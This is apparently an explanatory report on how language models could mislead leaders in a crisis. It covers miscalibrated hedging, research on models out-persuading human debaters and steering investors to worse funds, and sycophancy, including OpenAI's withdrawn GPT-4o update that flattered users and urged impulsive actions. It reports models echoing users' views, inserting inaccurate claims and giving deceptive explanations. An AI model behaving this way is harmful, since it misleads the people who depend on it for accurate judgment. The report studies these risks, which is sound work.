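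A step with wording at 0.9 and internal confidence at 0.6 scores 0.7. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored between about 0.65 and 0.79 overall on tests in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Their wording stayed fairly decisive even on tests where most of their answers were wrong. The small DeepSeek model correctly answered 76% of a set of legal questions, with wording at 0.67. It correctly answered only 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its wording was about as decisive, at 0.68.

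Training a model to reason can make it sound more cautious without making it less confident internally. Gani and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the wording fell from 0.80 in the original to 0.46 in the trained version, while internal confidence rose slightly. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53 on one measure. The trained version had apparently learned to express hesitation and correct itself as a matter of style. A leader who reads such a text could put too little trust in a well-founded judgment.

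These results call for some caution because the three methods Gani and colleagues used to estimate internal confidence often disagreed about the same text. It therefore isn't clear that a model has one "true" confidence for its words to match. The scores also apply to the reasoning steps, which a leader might never see, rather than to the finished answer.

### Why training may discourage hedges

Developers commonly adjust a model by having people compare pairs of its answers and training it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Suppose one answer reads "the trucks indicate preparation for a strike" and the other "the trucks may indicate preparation for a strike, but they also fit the annual exercise". A rater who cannot check the facts may pick the first because it is clearer and seems more helpful. If many raters do the same, the model learns to express less doubt, whether or not the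 doubt is justified.

Rathi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhou and others that proposes this explanation. The paper also suggests that text from online forums plays a part, since answers there often contain hedges while questions sound confident. Neither explanation is firmly established, but the medical experiment gives the first some indirect support, because participants were less willing to use a system whose answers included "I'm not sure" even though it helped them. If preference is the cause, developers could change it by rewarding hedges that match the model's accuracy.

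There is good evidence that models can hedge much better than they usually do. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models short factual questions, first without further instructions and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The team trained a program on human ratings to score how confident the wording of each answer was. They then grouped answers with similar scores and measured the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

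| Model | Average gap, no instruction | Average gap, told to hedge | Right answer sounds surer than wrong one, no instruction | Right answer sounds surer than wrong one, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 points | 20 points | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano | 61 points | 33 points | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 points | 34 points | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 points | 19 points | 51% | 70% |
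| GPT-5 | 47 points | 47 points | 50% | 53% |

One added instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges a fairly good guide to its accuracy. The instruction hardly changed GPT-5, the largest model of its family in the test, and GPT-5's wording remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A briefing office cannot assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another, or on the same developer's next release. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

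Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's hedges matched its accuracy better when it reasoned before answering. Gani and colleagues found no such benefit from reasoning. In their tests, prompts designed to make wording more faithful to the model's internal confidence raised accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged. Both papers can be right because Tao and colleagues compared the wording of final answers with the facts, while Gani and colleagues compared the wording of reasoning steps with the model's internal confidence, mostly in smaller models. The comparison with the facts matters more for a leader.

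Further training can teach a model to hedge sensibly without being told to. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples in which the strength of the wording matched how consistently the model answered each question. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the average gap fell from 44 to 28 points, and the chance that a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one rose from 50% to 73%. On the harder set that had supplied the training questions, the gap fell only from 78 to 76 points. The benefit differed greatly between these two kinds of factual question, and neither is much like judging whether an adversary means to attack.

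## How far can language models change people's minds by argument?

A model that hedges well can still mislead a reader through the arguments it chooses. In the fuel-truck case, it could list every fact that suggests an attack, with a careful "probably" in each sentence, and leave out the yearly exercise. Researchers have studied this kind of one-sided argument mainly by instructing models to change people's political opinions. Recent models do this better than champion debaters and professional canvassers, probably because they produce many specific claims quickly. None of these experiments tested a model asked for a neutral briefing, so the results apply only partly to crisis briefings.

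### Models against debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 online volunteers chatted by text with either a model or a human persuader, without knowing which. In the first three of four experiments, each volunteer rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

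The researchers picked 87 of the human persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56, including four world champions, were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | Models' lead over them |
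|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary volunteers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The models therefore moved people by about 13 points. In a second analysis, their lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points, so the exact gap depends on the method. The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages but were not clearly more persuasive (p = .20). Among volunteers who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

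In the fourth experiment, each volunteer received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence. The sums were small, but the result shows that the models' advantage extends beyond rating-scale answers to what people do with money.

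### Many claims, delivered quickly

The best evidence on what makes a model persuasive comes from a larger, earlier project with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Models moved people by 8.3 points with the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", and by 10.6 with an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques from political campaigning, including recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

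The team also counted *fact-checkable claims*, meaning specific statements that somebody could look up. *Claim density* is the number of such claims in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 with the other instructions. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

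Telling a model to use facts changes more than the number of facts it gives, so these results don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in the debating experiments. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, whereas the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held some models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Volunteers' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

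This is good evidence that the models win by saying more, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is what matters. The restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims at once. The restricted models also still made far more claims than the humans they tied with. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies that they made between four and five after coaching. If only the number of claims mattered, the restricted models should have won with their 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them more skilfully.

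The researchers suggest three reasons why a large number of claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The last would be the most worrying in a briefing. A model could add to the fuel-truck paragraph the number of trucks, their capacity, each base's distance from the border and the dates of the last three recall orders. Even if every figure were correct, none would help a leader tell an attack from an exercise.

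Emotional appeal explains the models' success less well. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Confident wording doesn't explain it either. The models used fewer intensifying words than the humans, though also fewer hedges, and controlling for these differences did not reduce the models' lead. Flattery is harder to rule out, because the closest measures of it are ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood.

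Tailoring arguments to the individual also seems to matter less than people once feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated either a human or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents had personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 with this information and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 without the information had a smaller lead, which could be due to chance (p = .31).

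Those results don't establish that personal data is the key to persuasion. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data is not statistically significant (p = .07), although the study was too small to rule out a large one. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers. In the much larger 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues put the gain from personalisation at 0.43 points. Knowing a leader's background would therefore probably help a model only slightly to argue for a given conclusion. This inference does not cover a model that adjusts its conclusion to what the leader already believes.

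### The loss of accuracy

In the 2025 project, the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A separate model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under a different instruction. That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

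The researchers also estimated what a model would do with the most persuasive combination of settings:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. A person in the most persuasive conditions saw roughly seven times as many false claims, and persuasion was 6.5 points higher.

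The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models pushed to supply more facts may make more false claims because they run out of accurate ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable. Training models on examples of successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points, with no significant change in persuasion.

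People in these conversations were poor at noticing the errors. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the volunteers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to volunteers feeling they had learned a lot. An analyst who asks a model to "add more supporting evidence" to an assessment could therefore introduce errors while making the reader feel better informed. Somebody has to check the claims before the assessment reaches the leader, and each added claim makes checking take longer.

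### When the argument is for the wrong answer

A person who changes their mind about tax policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. To find out whether a model can argue people into a clear error, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave investors a choice with one right answer. Each investor decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units on each purchase and 3% at the end. The fund that pays more depends only on the amount invested, because both rise and fall together:

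> 45 units per purchase: (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1, against (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8
>
> 100 units per purchase: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2, against (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

The first provider is better for someone who invests 45 units, and the second for someone who invests 100. This is true whatever the market does and however much risk the investor likes.

Some investors could consult a GPT-5 mini chatbot instructed to promote one randomly chosen provider. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, so it was arguing against an answer it could easily find. Other investors got advice from a person who earned a bonus if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

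| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another volunteer | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of right choices by more than 23 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by more than 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Most of the human advisers were amateurs. The professionals were nearly as persuasive as the chatbots when promoting the worse fund, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

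Investors who consulted the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would earn a bonus based on their choice. They followed the advice as readily as other investors did. But they didn't know which choice would earn the bonus, so they couldn't use the warning to tell good advice from bad. Telling a leader only that "AI helped to prepare this assessment" would have a similar weakness.

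Many of the investors misled by a chatbot would probably have chosen correctly on their own. Among those who had invested enough for the fund with the lower percentage fee to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the other fund. Some of them may have been following a rule of thumb, "pick the lower percentage", that happened to give the right answer, so the drop does not show that competence gives no protection. Among investors for whom that rule gave the wrong answer, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and good advice from a chatbot raised this to between 74% and 86%.

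The fund experiment fits less well with the idea that volume persuades. Investors most commonly sent one message, so a single reply was often enough. The chatbot's replies were longer than the human ones, but neither their length nor several other measures of style explained its lead. A rating of overall persuasiveness did explain much of it, but GPT-5 mini produced that rating and had also written the chatbot's advice, so it may give higher ratings to arguments like its own.

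In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested false explanations for factual claims. They asked 589 online participants to rate the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5. After each rating, participants saw an AI verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and could revise their answer. Some participants also read an explanation by GPT-3, now a very old model.

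An earlier report of the experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of the effects. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the effect came from the verdict itself. Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings if people already leaned towards the truth.

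Participants were better at noticing bad logic than bad facts. For false headlines, a misleading explanation was 0.35 points less convincing when its conclusion didn't follow from the facts it gave. A leader reading a paragraph about fuel trucks can use the same skill, without access to the intelligence, by asking whether the trucks would look any different in an ordinary exercise. But that question won't help if the paragraph's logic is sound and one of its facts is false.

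### From political opinions to a briefing

The clearest reason to expect a weaker effect in a briefing is that the model is asked for a neutral assessment, which removes the deliberate selection of evidence for one side. Neutral and persuasive requests still overlap, because the most persuasive instruction in the 2025 project was to present facts and evidence, which is roughly what a briefing office wants. Officials may also ask for advocacy. An adviser who favours moving the aircraft could have a model write the best case for it and pass on the result as background. The experiments apply fairly directly to that situation.

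A conversation with GPT-4.5 was also 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Key judgments are even shorter and have no room for 37 claims. When the models had to write at human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than skilled humans. A single model-written paragraph may therefore persuade a leader no more than a good analyst's paragraph would. The risk is greater when a leader questions a chatbot for half an hour before a meeting, because the model can answer every doubt in more detail.

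The effect is probably larger for a leader who has limited ability to check the briefing. The volunteers in the debating experiments were discussing British policy, which most of them knew something about, and the models' lead was larger among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). A leader may know almost nothing about an adversary's missile bases beyond what the briefing contains. Unlike the volunteers, the leader could call in an expert, but only if there is time and some reason to doubt the text.

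The effects fade over months. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked their volunteers about the same policies again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign that starts a year before the vote, but it is little help to a leader in a crisis who has to decide by the evening, while the effect is strongest.

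Other differences could make a leader easier or harder to persuade. The volunteers were strangers to their persuaders, whereas a leader may have known a briefer for years and trust that person far more than any software. Changing a leader's opinion also may not change their decision. Earlier research cited in the debating study found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a president deciding whether to move aircraft, or whether high stakes would make a president more careful or more eager for a clear answer.

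Volunteers and investors also heard from only one persuader in each conversation. In a crisis team, someone who knows about the yearly exercise can object as soon as the chatbot's answer is read out, though a leader who consults the chatbot alone wouldn't hear that objection. The experiments don't measure how much such an objection would reduce a model's influence.

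## Do language models tell leaders what they already believe?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each model which side to argue. A leader may unintentionally do much the same by typing "I'm convinced they are about to strike" before asking a chatbot what to do about the aircraft. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's view at the expense of accuracy. A leader may mistake a sycophantic reply for a second opinion when it partly restates their own view more fluently.

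Researchers have found sycophancy in models from several developers, and it tends to increase as the user sounds more confident. Newer models seem less prone to it and don't just repeat whatever the user says. For a leader, the main problem is that a sycophantic model's agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

### How a mild preference for agreement grows

The preference training that may discourage hedges can also encourage agreement. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program called a *reward model* learns from raters' comparisons to predict which answer they would choose. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer agreement, the reward model gives it higher scores and the chatbot learns to agree more often.

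*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the team calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

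Some raters may choose an answer that agrees because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, preferred a persuasive endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Few raters could check a claim about a foreign leader's plans either. The test was severe, though, because the team had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts.

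Training can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the simplest case, raters treat all agreeing answers alike and all corrections alike, and the theory reduces to one line:

> odds of agreement after training = odds before training × (odds that a rater prefers agreement)ᵝ

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose a user wrongly believes the fuel trucks mean war, and raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1).

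| Training pressure (β) | Agreement after training, if it was 40% before | Agreement after training, if it was 1% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 84% | 7.1% |

With these invented inputs, a model that had no firm answer about the trucks ends up agreeing with the user most of the time, while one that almost always corrected the user still almost always does so. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the model has no firm answer, which probably include most questions about what an adversary will do next.

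The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training, so Shapira and colleagues also examined publicly available reward models. For each factual question on which a user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. For the rest, corrections scored higher, and selecting high-scoring answers made sycophancy rarer. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects, and Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before preference training, so the ratings are probably not the only cause.

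A model can only be sycophantic if something in the conversation reveals the user's view, such as an open statement, a loaded question like "Why are they preparing to strike?", or a series of earlier remarks. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of five chatbots from 2023, accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer, even though they added that they were "really not sure". When users questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", one of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

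The chatbots also repeated users' mistakes that they knew enough to correct. All five could say who wrote each of 15 famous poems. But when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the chatbots often used the wrong name without comment. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models similarly agreed with a user's wrong sums, even though they could recognise them as wrong.

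### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Urging impulsive actions is especially worrying when the user is a leader in a crisis.

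OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

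Thumbs-up ratings may be particularly risky because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent raters, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, an agency that tuned its assistant on ratings from the officials who use it would be training it to agree with those officials.

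OpenAI's pre-release checks mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. A briefing office could easily make the same mistake if it judged a system by how satisfied the leader was, because a leader who enjoys being agreed with has no reason to complain.

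### What newer models do, and how users respond

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how the wording of a request affects sycophancy. The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question in ten other ways, as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction, for and against the claim. Some versions used "I" and others "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 resulting prompts ten times.

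GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. "I am convinced" also drew more sycophancy than "the user is convinced". *SWAY* (2026), which used a different measure, also found sycophancy strongest when users sounded most committed. A leader who is already sure is therefore more likely to get agreement, regardless of the evidence.

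The test's design partly explains the gap between questions and statements. A neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so an answer to it can hardly score for excessive agreement. The topics had no right answers, so the scores measure how one-sided or flattering replies were, not how often they were wrong. Most scores were low, with a median of 1. The two newer models scored clearly lower than GPT-4o, which is encouraging, but they were also the graders and may have been lenient towards answers like their own.

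Real conversations show similar variation between topics. According to an Anthropic report quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product. Of these topics, relationships may be the closest to a crisis, because the user describes an absent person's behaviour and motives and the model has only that account. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* raises the same concern about executives who ask a chatbot how to handle a difficult colleague.

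Sycophantic replies can also make people surer of themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or law-breaking. If people would approve of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. The Decoder reports that participants became more convinced that they were "in the right". According to TechTarget, they also rated the sycophantic replies more highly and trusted the model more.

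In one of these experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds. In The Decoder's example, the sycophantic model praised a user for leaving a sibling out of a family event, while the comparison model said this was unjustified and urged the user to consider the other side. The difference in certainty may therefore be partly due to the comparison model making people less sure, rather than flattery making them more sure. Personal quarrels also differ from crises between states, although in both, each side tends to think the other started it.

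A sycophantic model can still change people's minds. TechTarget describes a 2026 working paper from Carnegie Mellon University, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which the AI was measurably sycophantic but moved participants away from their starting positions on average. A model can shift its answer towards the user's view and still disagree. For example, a sycophantic model might tell a leader who expects war that the chance is 45%, when an impartial adviser would have said 30%. The leader might then be less worried than before but more worried than the evidence justifies.

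### How much a sycophantic adviser's agreement is worth

The cost can be calculated for a simple case. A leader thinks it 60% likely that the adversary is preparing an attack and asks an adviser, who answers yes or no. When the adviser judges the evidence independently, it is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. But in half of all cases it just echoes the leader. It therefore agrees in all of the echoed cases, and in the others whenever its own judgment happens to match the leader's:

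> agreement if the leader is right: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
>
> agreement if the leader is wrong: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the agreement is if the leader is right than if the leader is wrong. Here it is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. For an adviser that never echoes, it would be 0.8/0.2, or 4. The leader's starting odds are 60 to 40, which is also 1.5, and the agreement multiplies them:

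> leader who allows for the echo: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69%
>
> leader who doesn't notice the echo: 1.5 × 4 = 6, or about 86%

A leader who would move the aircraft only above 80% should wait for more evidence but would give the order.

| Share of cases in which the adviser echoes | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Leader at 60% should move to | Leader at 90% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|
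| None | 4.0 | 86% | 97% |
| A quarter | 2.1 | 76% | 95% |
| Half | 1.5 | 69% | 93% |
| Three-quarters | 1.2 | 64% | 91% |
| All | 1.0 | 60% | 90% |

If models echo users more often when the users sound surer, as the work on wording suggests, confident leaders learn the least from a model's agreement. Suppose a leader is 90% confident in a view and says so, and the model echoes such statements three-quarters of the time. The model's agreement should then raise the leader's confidence only to 91%. A leader who mistook the reply for an independent judgment would move to 97%, with about a third as much doubt as the evidence justifies.

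Disagreement is as informative as it would be from an adviser that never echoed, because the adviser disagrees only when it has judged for itself. It disagrees in 40% of cases if the leader is wrong and 10% if the leader is right, which is again a ratio of 4. A leader who starts out 60% confident of being right and hears "no" should fall to about 27%. But this leader would hear an objection only 22% of the time, compared with 44% from an adviser that never echoed.

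An adviser's disagreement is useful evidence only if the adviser never disagrees for the sake of it. In *SWAY*, one method of reducing sycophancy made Claude Haiku lean against some users who sounded committed to a view. That kind of disagreement is no better as evidence than agreement that only repeats what the user believes.

The 50% echo rate is an assumption. It can't be estimated from published sycophancy scores, because those measure tone, approval or lost accuracy on questions unlike an intelligence judgment. A real model may also shift its answer slightly toward the leader's view, instead of either repeating that view or answering independently. The error would be in the same direction, but a leader could not tell how large it was from a single reply.

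### Software that never learns the leader's opinion

A fixed numeric classifier, like the older aid in the fuel-truck case, takes no input about the leader's view. It returns 0.35 whether or not the leader expects war, as long as the data about the trucks and the intercepts are the same. If its output matches a leader's view, how strongly that supports the view depends on the classifier's accuracy.

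A warning model can still reflect other people's opinions. Its designers choose which signals it counts and which past crises it is trained on, and officials choose the score at which it raises an alarm. The trucks would trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. A leader who wants to hear about more threats can have the threshold lowered, and staff who know what the leader expects can leave the annual exercise out of the data. But someone has to make those changes deliberately, whereas one phrase in a question may bias a chatbot's answer.

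The classifier's advantage comes from its fixed procedure, not from giving a number. A leader who tells a chatbot what they believe and then asks it for a probability could get a sycophantic "80%". Simple software could turn the classifier's score into the sentence "An attack is less likely than not", which would be the same for every reader. A briefing office that replaces a chatbot's paragraphs with a chatbot's percentages may therefore still get sycophantic answers.

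### Kwik's warning about military systems

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) considers what sycophancy could do in systems that help armed forces choose targets and plan operations. Kwik, a researcher in international law, offers the article as an initial perspective to guide more detailed work. Some of his premises have experimental support, but he presents the military harms as theoretical.

| Kwik's claim | Support for it |
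|---|---|
| Models may align their answers with a user's incorrect view | Tested on general chatbots by Sharma and colleagues, among others |
| In the short term, sycophancy will worsen commanders' existing biases | An argument. Cheng and colleagues tested something similar, but on personal conflicts |
| In the long term, armed forces will come to trust these systems too much | An argument about whole organisations, which no experiment described here tested |
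| Better design can never remove the problem completely, so users need training too | An argument. Tests show that some fixes work only partly, which is weaker than "never" |

The claim about long-term trust is plausible because people seem to like and trust sycophantic models. But sycophancy could also reduce trust. Officers who notice a system agreeing with two colleagues who hold opposite views might stop using it, even for tasks it does well.

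*Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary by the Asser Institute, the research centre where Kwik works, describes how a system might tell an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. This would be sycophancy only if the system had information about the family and left it out to fit what the officer wanted. If nobody had reported the family, the system would lack the information, and training it to disagree with officers would not help. The experiment with misattributed poems shows that a chatbot can go along with a mistake it is able to correct, but the experiment used chatbots from 2023 and did not ask them to check targets.

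The example may soon be real. The Asser Institute says the Dutch army is developing its own version of ChatGPT, called DefGPT, to help its personnel in wartime, but does not say whether anyone has tested DefGPT for sycophancy.

### Human advisers who shade their reports

Human advisers also tell leaders what they want to hear, and may have more pressing reasons to do so. In *What They Want to Hear* (Lawfare, July 2026), former vice-presidential briefer Julia Curlee argues that US intelligence officers are learning from a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. This is one critic's account, and it does not measure how many judgments analysts have changed or withheld.

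An analyst's silence can mislead a leader as much as an echo of the leader's view. Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time but keeps quiet in half of the cases where the leader seems wrong to them. If the leader is right, the analyst raises no objection 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the leader is wrong, the figure is 60% (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). The likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as for the adviser that echoed the leader in half of all cases. A leader who treats the analyst's silence as approval again becomes too confident, going from 60% to 86%.

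The two problems can also add up. A leader who hears no objection from the analyst and then gets agreement from a sycophantic chatbot should move from 60% to about 77%, if the two assessments are independent. Taking both at face value would bring the leader to 96%. If the chatbot works from the same analyst's drafts, even 77% is too high, because its material would lack some of the same objections.

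Analysts and chatbots tell leaders what they already believe for different reasons, and the chances of detecting it also differ. An analyst who leaves something out of a report for fear of damaging their career knows it is missing and may tell a colleague, an ombudsman or, years later, a historian. A chatbot's sycophancy depends on its training and on what the user reveals, so an agency can give it the same evidence hundreds of times with opposite opinions attached and count how often the answer changes. The agency can't run that test on an analyst, who would recognise the file and realise what was going on.

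## Do professionals resist wrong machine advice, and does a crisis change that?

Most research on how trained people handle a machine's mistakes has studied physicians, who also must reach conclusions from incomplete evidence. In some experiments, experience helped physicians reject wrong advice, but in others even very experienced physicians often followed it. Officer cadets did better than civilians of their age on a simple military task. None of these experiments tested a serving leader, and none compared a prose assessment with a numeric output in a crisis. Friedman and colleagues gave military officers odds in words or percentages, but those odds came from human analysts.

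### Doctors and a chatbot with planted errors

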